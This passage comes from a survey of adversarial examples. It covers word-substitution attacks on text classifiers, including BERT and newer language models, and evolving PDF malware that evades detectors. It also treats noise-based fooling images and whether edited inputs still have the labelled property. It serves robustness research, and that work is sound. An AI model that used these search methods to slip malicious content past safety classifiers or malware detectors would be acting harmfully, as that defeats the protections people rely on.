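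With ten permitted replacements for each word, this sentence would have about 3 trillion versions, too many to test. The search is therefore greedy, meaning it takes the best replacement at each step and never reconsiders it. It can miss two replacements that flip the label only when made together.

### Three searches from 2017 to 2019

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the gradient of the loss to rank single-character edits. Their classifier represents each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. Replacing "d" with "P" changes the entry for "d" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "P" from 0 to 1. If the gradient at that position is 0.2 for "d" and 1.1 for "P", the estimated rise in the loss is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.

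One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, that covers 13,800 swaps, each of which would otherwise take one query to test. The estimate is linear, so it is only approximate for a change as large as a whole swap. HotFlip keeps the ten most promising edited texts at each step and calculates new gradients for them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. It flipped 98.16% of the labels. In a test that required at least 50% confidence in the wrong label, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about Soweto switched the network's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When people sorted the news items, the edits lowered their median accuracy only from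 87.49% to 85.71%.

Flipping labels by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to match the original word's part of speech and have a similar embedding, and they did not replace function words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two replacements flipped the labels of only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

Alzantot and colleagues instead used a genetic search, which keeps 60 edited versions of a text and improves them over up to 20 rounds. To make an edit, the search picks a word at random and finds up to eight near synonyms. It narrows these to the four that fit the sentence best according to a separate language model, then uses the one that most increases the wrong label's probability. It also combines pairs of high-scoring versions, taking each word from one or the other, and makes another edit to the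 result. If one version has replaced "plot" and another has replaced "kids", their combination may contain both replacements.

The target was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, trained on film reviews from IMDB. The genetic search flipped 97% of the labels while changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version flipped 52% of the labels and changed 19% of the words. In one example, "terrible" became "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places, and two milder words also changed. The label went from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%, although "horrific" is at least as harsh as "terrible".

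Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It follows the greedy procedure above, considering up to 50 near synonyms for each word and keeping those with the same part of speech. A second network then compares the whole edited text with the original, and TextFooler drops the replacement if they differ too much. The targets included BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model trained first on large amounts of text and then on each task.

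| Search | Classifier | Texts | Success rate | Average share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | character network | news items | 98.16% | 4.18% of characters |
| Genetic search | LSTM | IMDB reviews | 97% | 14.7% of words |
| Genetic search | small ReLU network | sentence pairs | 70% | 23% of words |
| TextFooler | LSTM | IMDB reviews | 99.7% | 5.1% of words |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 6.1% of words |
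| TextFooler | BERT | one-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 16.7% of words |

The sentence pairs come from the SNLI dataset. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes only to the second sentence, which averages nine words, so there were few words they could change.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on one-sentence reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues chose the words to change at random instead of by rank, and kept the share of changed words the same, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

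### How readers judged the edited texts

Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. both asked people to check the results. In the first study, 92.3% of answers gave the edited review the same sentiment as the original. In the second, people's labels for the original and edited reviews agreed 92% of the time. Jin et al. also asked whether the two versions were similar, and the average score was 0.91 out of 1.

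Morris and colleagues objected that readers may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits scored 3.28 on average and the genetic search's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found more errors after the edits than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic search's.

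Some of the flips were clearly invalid. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the label changed from positive to negative. In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, and between the original and edited texts to 0.98, on scales where 1 means identical. They also rejected any edit that introduced a grammar error. The rest of the search was the same as TextFooler's. The table shows the search's success against BERT before and after these changes.

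| Texts | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

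The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the success rate on one-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised the rate only to 11.6%.

Looser rules also explained why TextFooler had appeared to beat the genetic search. When Morris and colleagues ran both methods under the same rules, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the old rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed over 40 times as many queries.

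Morris and colleagues concluded that classifiers are relatively robust to existing synonym searches when edits must preserve meaning and grammar. But their limits also reject some genuine flips, because an edit can slightly change a review's meaning without making it more or less favourable. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT labelled the result positive with 86.6% confidence, although the review still contained the advice to "stay away". The strict search found no permitted flip for this review.

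Asking people for the label tests the property more directly. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked 378 adults to label texts edited by nine kinds of word search. They labeled 71.86% of the edited texts correctly, compared with 88.78% of the originals. For five of the nine searches, people would have mislabeled more than a quarter of the edited texts. The older success rates therefore included many false successes, but far fewer than the fall to between 5% and 15% suggests.

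People can also look for the edits themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to flip a classifier's label by changing words, while keeping the text's sentiment and making it sound natural. They flipped the label in 49% of cases. Other readers judged that 58% of these successful edits had kept the sentiment, so about 28% of all attempts flipped the label without changing the sentiment.

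*LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge texts edited to mislead BERT. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, but the edited reviews from five searches scored only 60.6% to 66.2% on its check. GPT-4o cannot fully replace human readers here, because an edit that misleads BERT may also mislead GPT-4o even when the sentiment is intact.

### Classifiers built on newer language models

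The classifiers in these early tests are small and old by current standards. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared BERT with two newer language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its search uses only the classifier's labels and up to 100 queries per text. It blanks out random words to find a small group that keeps the label the same, such as "great" and "character" in one favourable review, and then replaces those words with near synonyms.

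The table gives the success rates. Fine-tuned models had extra training on the task, while the untuned ones had none.

| Texts | BERT | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, untuned | Gemma 3, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9.7% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% | 46.2% | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 47.5% | 32.1% | 44.1% | 62.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% | 6.5% | 21.8% | 34.9% |
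| One-sentence film reviews (SST-2) | 30.6% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 54.6% |

Fine-tuning Qwen made the search less successful at flipping its label on all five datasets. On four of them, the search also succeeded less often against the fine-tuned model than against BERT. Without fine-tuning, Qwen changed its label for 93.5% of the Yahoo texts when the search replaced about 1% of the words. Its choice of topic was probably unstable even without a careful search.

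The low rates on Yelp are partly due to the limit on queries. A Yelp review averages about 152 words, so 100 queries are not enough to remove each word once, and TextFooler needed an average of 827 queries against BERT on such reviews. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which allows 512 edit steps, warns that small search budgets can make a model look more robust than it is.

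Morris and colleagues' criticism applies here too. For the sentence "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", Liang and colleagues' search selects "hard" and "resist", and they explain that changing these words "destroys the positive sentiment". An edit that destroys the positive sentiment also removes the property, so the new label may be right.

A more effective search can also place fewer limits on the changes it makes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes a genetic search for replacement words that fit the surrounding text, with no limit on part of speech or similarity. In the best case, it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older method called BAE cut it to 27.6%. However, the genetic search changed nearly twice as many words as BAE. In the paper's illustration, "green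 grapes are very tasty" becomes "green apples are highly tasty", which is still positive but describes a different fruit.

Other recent results vary with the model and the kind of edit. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that edits written by a language model misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B acting as classifiers. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) found that deleting, inserting or swapping characters could change language models' predictions, possibly because their training data lacked such errors. But *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym swaps, distracting sentences and older automated searches "barely move" Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence. The benchmark therefore tests attackers who write the description of the situation that Jev has to judge.

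### Files that have to keep working

Word similarity is a poor measure of whether an edited input still works when a computer has to run it. *WADBERT* (2026) tested several word searches on a classifier that detects attacks in web requests. One search produced requests with average similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets. The paper notes that these scores do not guarantee that a request still follows the rules of HTTP, the format for web requests, or still carries an attack. If an edit breaks the attack, "harmless" is the correct label, so the search has not produced a flip.

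Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021) write in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* that an edit to a malicious program must leave the file able to run and must not change what it does. Biggio and colleagues had tried to meet this requirement for PDF files by allowing only additions. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't guarantee that every edited file still works.

Xu, Qi and Evans tested the edited files themselves in 2016. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, their search began with a malicious PDF and used genetic programming, a form of genetic search for structured objects such as programs. Each variant had to still be malicious when opened in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The classifier then had to label the same file benign.

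The search found files that passed both tests. The classifiers included PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs. The variants did not have to be as close as possible to the original file, because the virtual machine checked the property directly.

A file that behaves maliciously in the virtual machine still has the property. If no malicious behaviour appears, the edit may have broken the file, or the file may not run on that particular simulated system. The check is therefore more likely to reject a valid variant than to accept a broken one. Opening every file this way takes time, so security products use trained classifiers even though this test is more direct.

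### Table entries that depend on each other

In a table, some columns hold facts that an applicant cannot change, such as a date of birth. Others hold categories, which, like words, have no values in between. Some columns may be calculated from others, so changing one entry requires changing another. Norms are also harder to interpret, because a one-unit change in income is not comparable to a one-year change in age.

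Suppose a lender's classifier uses an applicant's income, debt and ratio of debt to income. It multiplies the ratio by 10, adds the debt divided by 10,000, and refuses the loan if the result is above 6. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 18,000 has a ratio of 0.45, so the result is 4.5 + 1.8 = 6.3 and the classifier refuses the loan.

A search that treats the columns as independent could lower the ratio to 0.41 without changing the other values. The result of 5.9 would flip the label, but no real applicant can have these three values together. A valid search changes the debt and recalculates the ratio. With a debt of 17,000, the ratio is 0.425 and the result is 4.25 + 1.7 = 5.95, which also flips the label.

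The dependence between the columns helps the search here, because repaying 1,000 lowers both terms. If the ratio had stayed at 0.45, the debt would have had to fall to 15,000. But the applicant actually owes less now, so the risk of default may have changed too. A repayment of 1,000 probably makes little difference to that risk, but a much larger one could lower it enough to make the new label correct.

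## Inputs built from noise that get near-certain labels

Editing a real input can change the property along with the label. A search for an image labeled "lion" can instead start from random noise, which shows no lion. The search could still gradually draw a lion, and then the label would be right, so the result is a fooling input only if people see no lion in it.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced the best-known examples in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used LeNet, a small network that mislabelled 0.94% of MNIST digits, and AlexNet, a larger one that mislabelled 42.6% of ImageNet photographs across 1,000 classes. They had hoped their search would produce recognisable pictures.

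### Mutation, selection and an archive

Most of their images came from an evolutionary search, which changes images at random and keeps the best ones. The search needs the network's confidence in every class but no gradient. For each class, it archives the image with the highest confidence found so far, called the champion.

```
start:    make random images and fill the archive
repeat for each new image:
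    choose:    pick an image from the archive at random
    mutate:    change it at random
    query:     read the network's confidence in every class
    replace:   for each class, keep the new image if its
               confidence beats the current champion's
```

The archive allows progress on one class to help another. Suppose the current "starfish" champion scores 6% for its class and the "baseball" champion scores 5% for its own. If a mutation of the starfish champion scores 3% for "starfish" and 8% for "baseball", it doesn't replace the starfish champion but becomes the new baseball champion.

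Nguyen and colleagues encoded images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently. Each value's chance of mutating starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations.

With the pattern-based encoding, the search mutates a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, using simple functions such as sines and Gaussian curves. A Gaussian curve centred on the middle of the image has the same value at equal distances to the left and right, so it makes the two halves mirror each other. A sine of the vertical position produces repeating bands. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way.

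This encoding can draw recognisable objects. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used it to evolve pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's label for a picture often matched the name people had given it. The search could therefore have produced pictures that looked like the objects named by the labels.

### Confidence on digits and photographs

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, all within 50 generations. The pattern-based encoding reached 99.99% confidence after a few generations. Its images tended to contain vertical bars when labelled "1" and a horizontal bar in the lower half when labelled "2".

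ImageNet was harder, especially for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding had a median confidence of 21.59%, although it produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The pattern-based encoding had a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

AlexNet's median confidence on real ImageNet photographs was 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. Rejecting every label with less than 86.7% confidence would discard half of the correctly labelled photographs and still accept more than half of the pattern-based images.

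The low median for the direct encoding is probably due more to a weak search than to the network's resistance to such images. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on individual pixels, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus very faint noise. For the 20 example classes they show, this produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. Shrinking the change by 1% at every step made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. Stronger blurring made some images even more recognisable, but confidence for many classes then never reached 99%.

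Nguyen and colleagues judged for themselves whether the images were recognisable, without testing other people. This is easy to judge for static but harder for the patterns. Their "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and their "baseball" has red stitching on white. They acknowledge that people can often see why an image got its label once they know the label, and that some images, such as the "bagel" and the "strawberry", do resemble their class.

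Many patterns also repeat the same element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They take this as evidence that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure. For example, extra buttons raised the network's confidence that an image showed a remote control, even though a real one has a limited number of buttons.

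Images made for the many dog and cat classes got unusually low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned these animals better because it was trained on more images of them. It may also be hard to find a pattern that scores high for one breed but not for similar breeds, so the probability would be split among them.

### Fooling a second network

Nguyen and colleagues tested the patterns on other networks to see whether they worked only on the one that had guided the search. Networks of the same design differed only in their random starting weights.

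| Networks | Images with the same label from both | Same label, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Two MNIST networks of the same design | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Two ImageNet networks of the same design | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Images evolved on AlexNet, tested on GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |
| Images evolved on GoogLeNet, tested on AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |

With 1,000 classes, a random guess would match the original label 0.1% of the time, so even a 17.3% match rate means that the networks respond to many of the same things. High confidence carried over much less often on ImageNet.

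Requiring several networks to agree did not prevent fooling either. When the search used the average confidence of three networks with different designs, that average reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations.

These transfer results come from the pattern-based encoding, whose images often contain recognisable parts of the class. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) states that images from an unrestricted search over pixels transfer poorly, because the search can exploit quirks of a single model.

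### Training with a class for fooling images

One defence is to retrain the network with an extra class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with pattern-based images. On MNIST, they added 6,000 of them as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved images against that network, added 1,000 of those, and repeated the process.

Median confidence in the newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but returned to 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

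On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that generated patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the encoding, so the improvement may not extend to images made by gradient ascent.

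Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, point out two general problems with adding an extra class for inputs that belong to no known class. Training requires a way to generate representative examples of these inputs, and they far outnumber ordinary ones.

Kardan and Stanley changed the network's output layer. Each class has several output units, and the network multiplies their outputs to get the class's score. With two units per class, training pushes each unit of the right class towards 0.5. The score is four times the product of the two outputs, so two outputs of 0.5 give a score of 1, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, which also add up to 1, give only 0.36. The units compete during training, and Kardan and Stanley expect their outputs to be similar near the training examples and different elsewhere.

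They tested both designs on MNIST with another network that learns to generate fooling images. Across 200 attempts, it always produced an image that the ordinary network labelled with more than 99% confidence, needing fewer than 13 updates on average. Against the changed network, it succeeded in 47% of attempts and needed more than 5,000 updates on average. Both networks labelled about 99% of real test digits correctly.

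Even without a search, the ordinary network confidently labelled more than 60% of uniformly random images "8", while the changed network labelled none of them confidently. Kardan and Stanley counted an attempt as a failure if it had not succeeded after 10,000 updates, so fooling images may still have existed for the 53% of attempts that failed.

### Measuring how widely the accepted inputs spread

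Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region of the input space labeled "lion" may be far larger than the region of lion photographs. For many networks, confidence provably approaches 100% as inputs move farther from the data.

In the March 2026 preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli try to measure this excess. For each class, they study the inputs that get the label with more than 90% confidence. To find one, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the label's probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this from new noise to collect many samples.

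They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. They find directions at right angles to each other along which the samples vary without correlation, and calculate the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of entries in an image. If three directions have variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. If only one direction has any variance, the ratio is 1. Shirian and colleagues applied the same formula to the entries of a perturbation.

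On CIFAR-10, samples from an ordinary network had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 80%, samples from an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues also estimated dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples. For each sample, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds 1.1 for a fraction 1.1⁻ᵈ of samples, which is 83% in 2 dimensions and 15% in 20. On CIFAR-10, this method gave about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the network's samples. The second figure is a lower bound because a reliable estimate in so many dimensions would need far more samples.

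Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept, with high confidence, exponentially many images that people would reject. They propose that this is the origin of adversarial examples. Other researchers have proposed different explanations.

### Why more directions could bring an input closer

To connect the number of directions with adversarial examples, Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model in which the accepted inputs form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. It extends in d of the D directions, and its centre is a random point in the space of images. The average squared distance from another random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

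(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths, and the second term is zero if R exceeds √(d/6).

Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds about 1/6 to the squared distance. In the d directions it covers, the random image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends about a fraction R of that distance.

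Salvatore and colleagues draw the half-widths evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives a squared distance of 510 when d = 10, almost the same as the 512 between two random images, and about 13 when d = 3,060. They quote about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, which may come from their simulation.

The large drop depends on the size of the ellipsoid as well as the number of directions, so a region with many dimensions isn't necessarily close. A ball of radius 1 extends in all 3,072 directions, but the formula puts it at a squared distance of 468, almost as far away as a random image.

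The model's distances are also too large to explain actual adversarial examples. A squared distance of 13 means a perturbation of length 3.6. Changing each entry by up to 8/255, a common limit on CIFAR-10, gives a length of at most 1.74, and Carlini and Wagner produced a randomly chosen wrong label with perturbations whose average length was 0.33.

### Comparing networks of different robustness

If the explanation is right, networks that resist attacks better should have samples that are less spread out. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and they found the same trend on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs.

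Four networks illustrate how the samples changed along with the ratio:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | noise |
| 43.21% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | recognisable for these three classes |

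When a sample from a robust network looks like a horse, the label "horse" is no longer clearly false. So a procedure that produces fooling inputs for one network can produce inputs that have something like the labeled property for another.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far each search moved from its starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for networks whose samples had the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest, which is a typical change of 0.44 per entry on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest accepted input, because the search does not minimize distance. In a test on the "truck" class, starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances and much the same ranking of networks.

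### What the ratio can and cannot measure

The participation ratio describes how the samples spread, not the dimension of the region they come from. Because a network's confidence changes continuously with its input, an image with 95% confidence stays above 90% after any small enough change, in any direction. The accepted region therefore generally has all 3,072 dimensions, even for a robust network whose samples have a ratio of 250.

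The ratio can be low even when there is some spread in every direction. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other 3,071 have a variance of 0.01 each, the ratio is only 1.7. The same caution applies to the photographs. Adding faint random noise to a photograph of a cat changes it in thousands of directions, and people still see a cat. So the images people would call cats also extend in every direction, although camera pictures hardly vary in most of them.

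The starting noise has a large effect on the ratio for ordinary networks. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its ratio is 3,072, though an estimate from a million samples would be slightly lower, about 3,063, because the sample is finite. The reported 3,060 is almost the same, as one would expect if the search barely changes the noise before it reaches 90% confidence.

This also means that the ratio and the distance are not independent evidence. A search that moves only a little keeps nearly all the spread of the noise, but one that moves far can lose most of it and gather its samples in a few directions. A network less sensitive to small changes would produce longer searches and probably lower ratios.

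The short distance still supports the view, without an estimate of dimension, that ordinary networks accept far too many images as members of a class. Almost any random image lies close to one that such a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and the same is true of the other classes. People see only noise in both images.

The comparison across networks shows only a correlation. Adversarial training may reduce both the spread of the samples and the success of attacks without one causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of the networks was trained to lower the ratio. An experiment that lowered the ratio directly and then measured robust accuracy would test their explanation better.

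An earlier paper that shares two authors found the opposite relationship, using a different measure and a different kind of robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for a class within random flat slices of the input space. A slice needs fewer dimensions to meet a region that has more, just as a random line in three-dimensional space usually meets a plane but misses another line. If slices of 30 dimensions are just enough to find a class on CIFAR-10, its estimated dimension is 3,072 − 30 = 3,042.

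Fort and colleagues, mostly using a 50% confidence threshold, estimated more than 3,000 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 class on an ordinary network. Networks with higher estimates were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions, and larger training sets also raised the estimates. They did not measure robustness against adversarial searches, so their result does not directly contradict the later one, but it shows that a lower dimension does not accompany every kind of robustness.

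### The same model, searched differently

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which rates how well a text matches a picture. Ordinary pictures score about 0.3 for a vague text such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The researchers collected images that scored at least 0.6. For texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. The meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave nearly the same ratio, and the images for both kinds of text looked like noise.

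A meaningless text describes no property that a picture could have, so this is an especially clear case of a high score without a property. The equal ratios also suggest that the measure depends little on whether the text means anything. The threshold of 0.6 excludes most ordinary photographs, so it is hard to treat the collected images as a larger version of the set of real bedrooms.

A different search can use CLIP to produce recognisable pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) build each picture from layers ranging from a single colour value to 224 × 224 pixels, which they enlarge to full size and add together. The search adjusts all the layers at once, so it can change the colour of a large area as easily as a single pixel. At each step, it averages the gradient over 32 copies of the picture with random shifts and added noise, which favours features that survive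 these changes.

When Fort and Whitaker searched individual pixels, they got the usual noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts and noise and using three CLIP models together produced some structure, and adding the layers produced recognisable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland. They conclude that the images matching a text include both recognisable pictures and noise-like patterns, and that the search determines which kind one finds. Samples from the layered search would probably have a much lower participation ratio than samples from a pixel search, even with the same model and threshold.

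## Checking that the property is still absent

A search that changes a real input can end at a picture that really has the labelled property, just as a search that starts from noise can. If a classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "dog", it is wrong only if the picture doesn't now show a dog. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* explicitly requires the oracle to give the changed input the same label as the original. Most earlier definitions left this condition out because they assumed that a small enough change could not affect the oracle's answer.

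### Norms, people and independent tests

In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) formalize the condition by requiring the oracle's score for the original class to stay above its score for every other class. Nobody knows the oracle's score function, so they replace the condition with a limit on the perturbation's norm. Nearly all searches on images use such a limit because they can apply it at every step without asking anyone. But the limit works as a check only if no perturbation within it changes the property.

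Another check is to ask people to label the altered input. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, warn against treating human answers as correct by definition. Whether a number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on what people say. Altered photographs are harder to judge because they no longer record a real scene, so their "real" class is unclear. For most altered pictures, the best evidence available is still the answer people give when they have enough time to consider it.

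An independent test can check some properties directly. The virtual machine tests whether a file is malicious, and division tests whether a number is prime, but no comparable test exists for whether a picture shows a cat.

The question people are asked also matters. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether pictures had been altered, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Their answers measure how visible the changes are. A scratched photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a visible change doesn't make a flip invalid.

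### Two pictures at the same distance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that is hard to see. Both perturbations have an ℓ2 size of 19, but only the pineapple changes the true class.

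Replacing a small object can have the same ℓ2 size as a slight change to every pixel. Suppose the object covers 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 colour picture. Replacing it changes 3,000 values, and if each changes by 0.35, the ℓ2 size is √(3,000 × 0.35²), or about 19. A perturbation of the same size spread evenly over the whole picture changes each value by about 0.05, or about 12 brightness levels.

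A perturbation that changes what a picture shows can be smaller than one that is nearly invisible. In an example from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry takes a perturbation of size 23.2, while a nearly invisible perturbation of the same photograph has size 24.3. They concede that the class is ambiguous here because the picture contains two objects.

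Limits on the largest single change have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and another in which 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which disputes a published attack on one defence, reports that even 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw. The observation is informal and comes without a count, but 8/255 is the usual limit for CIFAR pictures.

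A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Their ideal distance puts every input of x's class closer to x than any input of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, one could label any input correctly by finding the nearest example.

### When the class changes and the label does not

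A classifier can also keep its label when the property has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues call an input made to cause this an invariance-based adversarial example. Their simplest case is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most changes smaller than 0.5 have no effect on it, so it resists ordinary searches for label-flipping changes well. But someone can add grey strokes of brightness 0.45 to a "1" until people read it as a "4". The first step turns those strokes black, so the classifier still labels the image "1".

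Jacobsen and colleagues also use a task with two concentric spheres to show how closely the two errors are related. In two dimensions, the true class of a point (a, b) is "inner" if it lies at distance 1 from the centre and "outer" if it lies at distance 1.3. A faulty classifier uses only a and labels the point "outer" when a exceeds 1.15.

- Moving the outer point (1.3, 0) to (1, 0.83) keeps its distance at 1.3, but the label flips to "inner".
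- Moving the inner point (1, 0) to (1, 0.83) makes it an outer point, but the label stays "inner".

Both changes end at the same wrongly labelled point. We call it a false flip or a missed change depending only on where the search started.

To produce missed changes on MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues used a search that never consults the classifier it will test:

1. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training digits from other classes, and find the one closest to the original.
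2. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
3. Apply every combination of clusters to the original.
4. Keep the result that a generative network rates as the most plausible digit of the new class.

In one example, changing one of three clusters turns an 8 into a 3. The mean change was 25.9 pixels out of 784. For ℓ∞ budgets, a simpler search blends the original image with a similar digit from another class as far as the budget allows.

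Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. They all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. For the search that changed few pixels, Jacobsen and colleagues report in their text that at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 digits and on the old label for 34, while fewer than 70% agreed on any label for the other 18. Their table gives a success rate of 55%, which probably counts the most common answer even when fewer than 70% gave it. In Tramèr and colleagues' later tests, the ℓ∞ search changed the human label of 21% of digits with a budget of 0.3 and 37% with 0.4. When one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand with a budget of 0.4, the human label changed for 88% of them.

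The next table gives the share of successfully altered digits on which the classifier agreed with the new human label. Binary-ABS is a defence that converts each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit.

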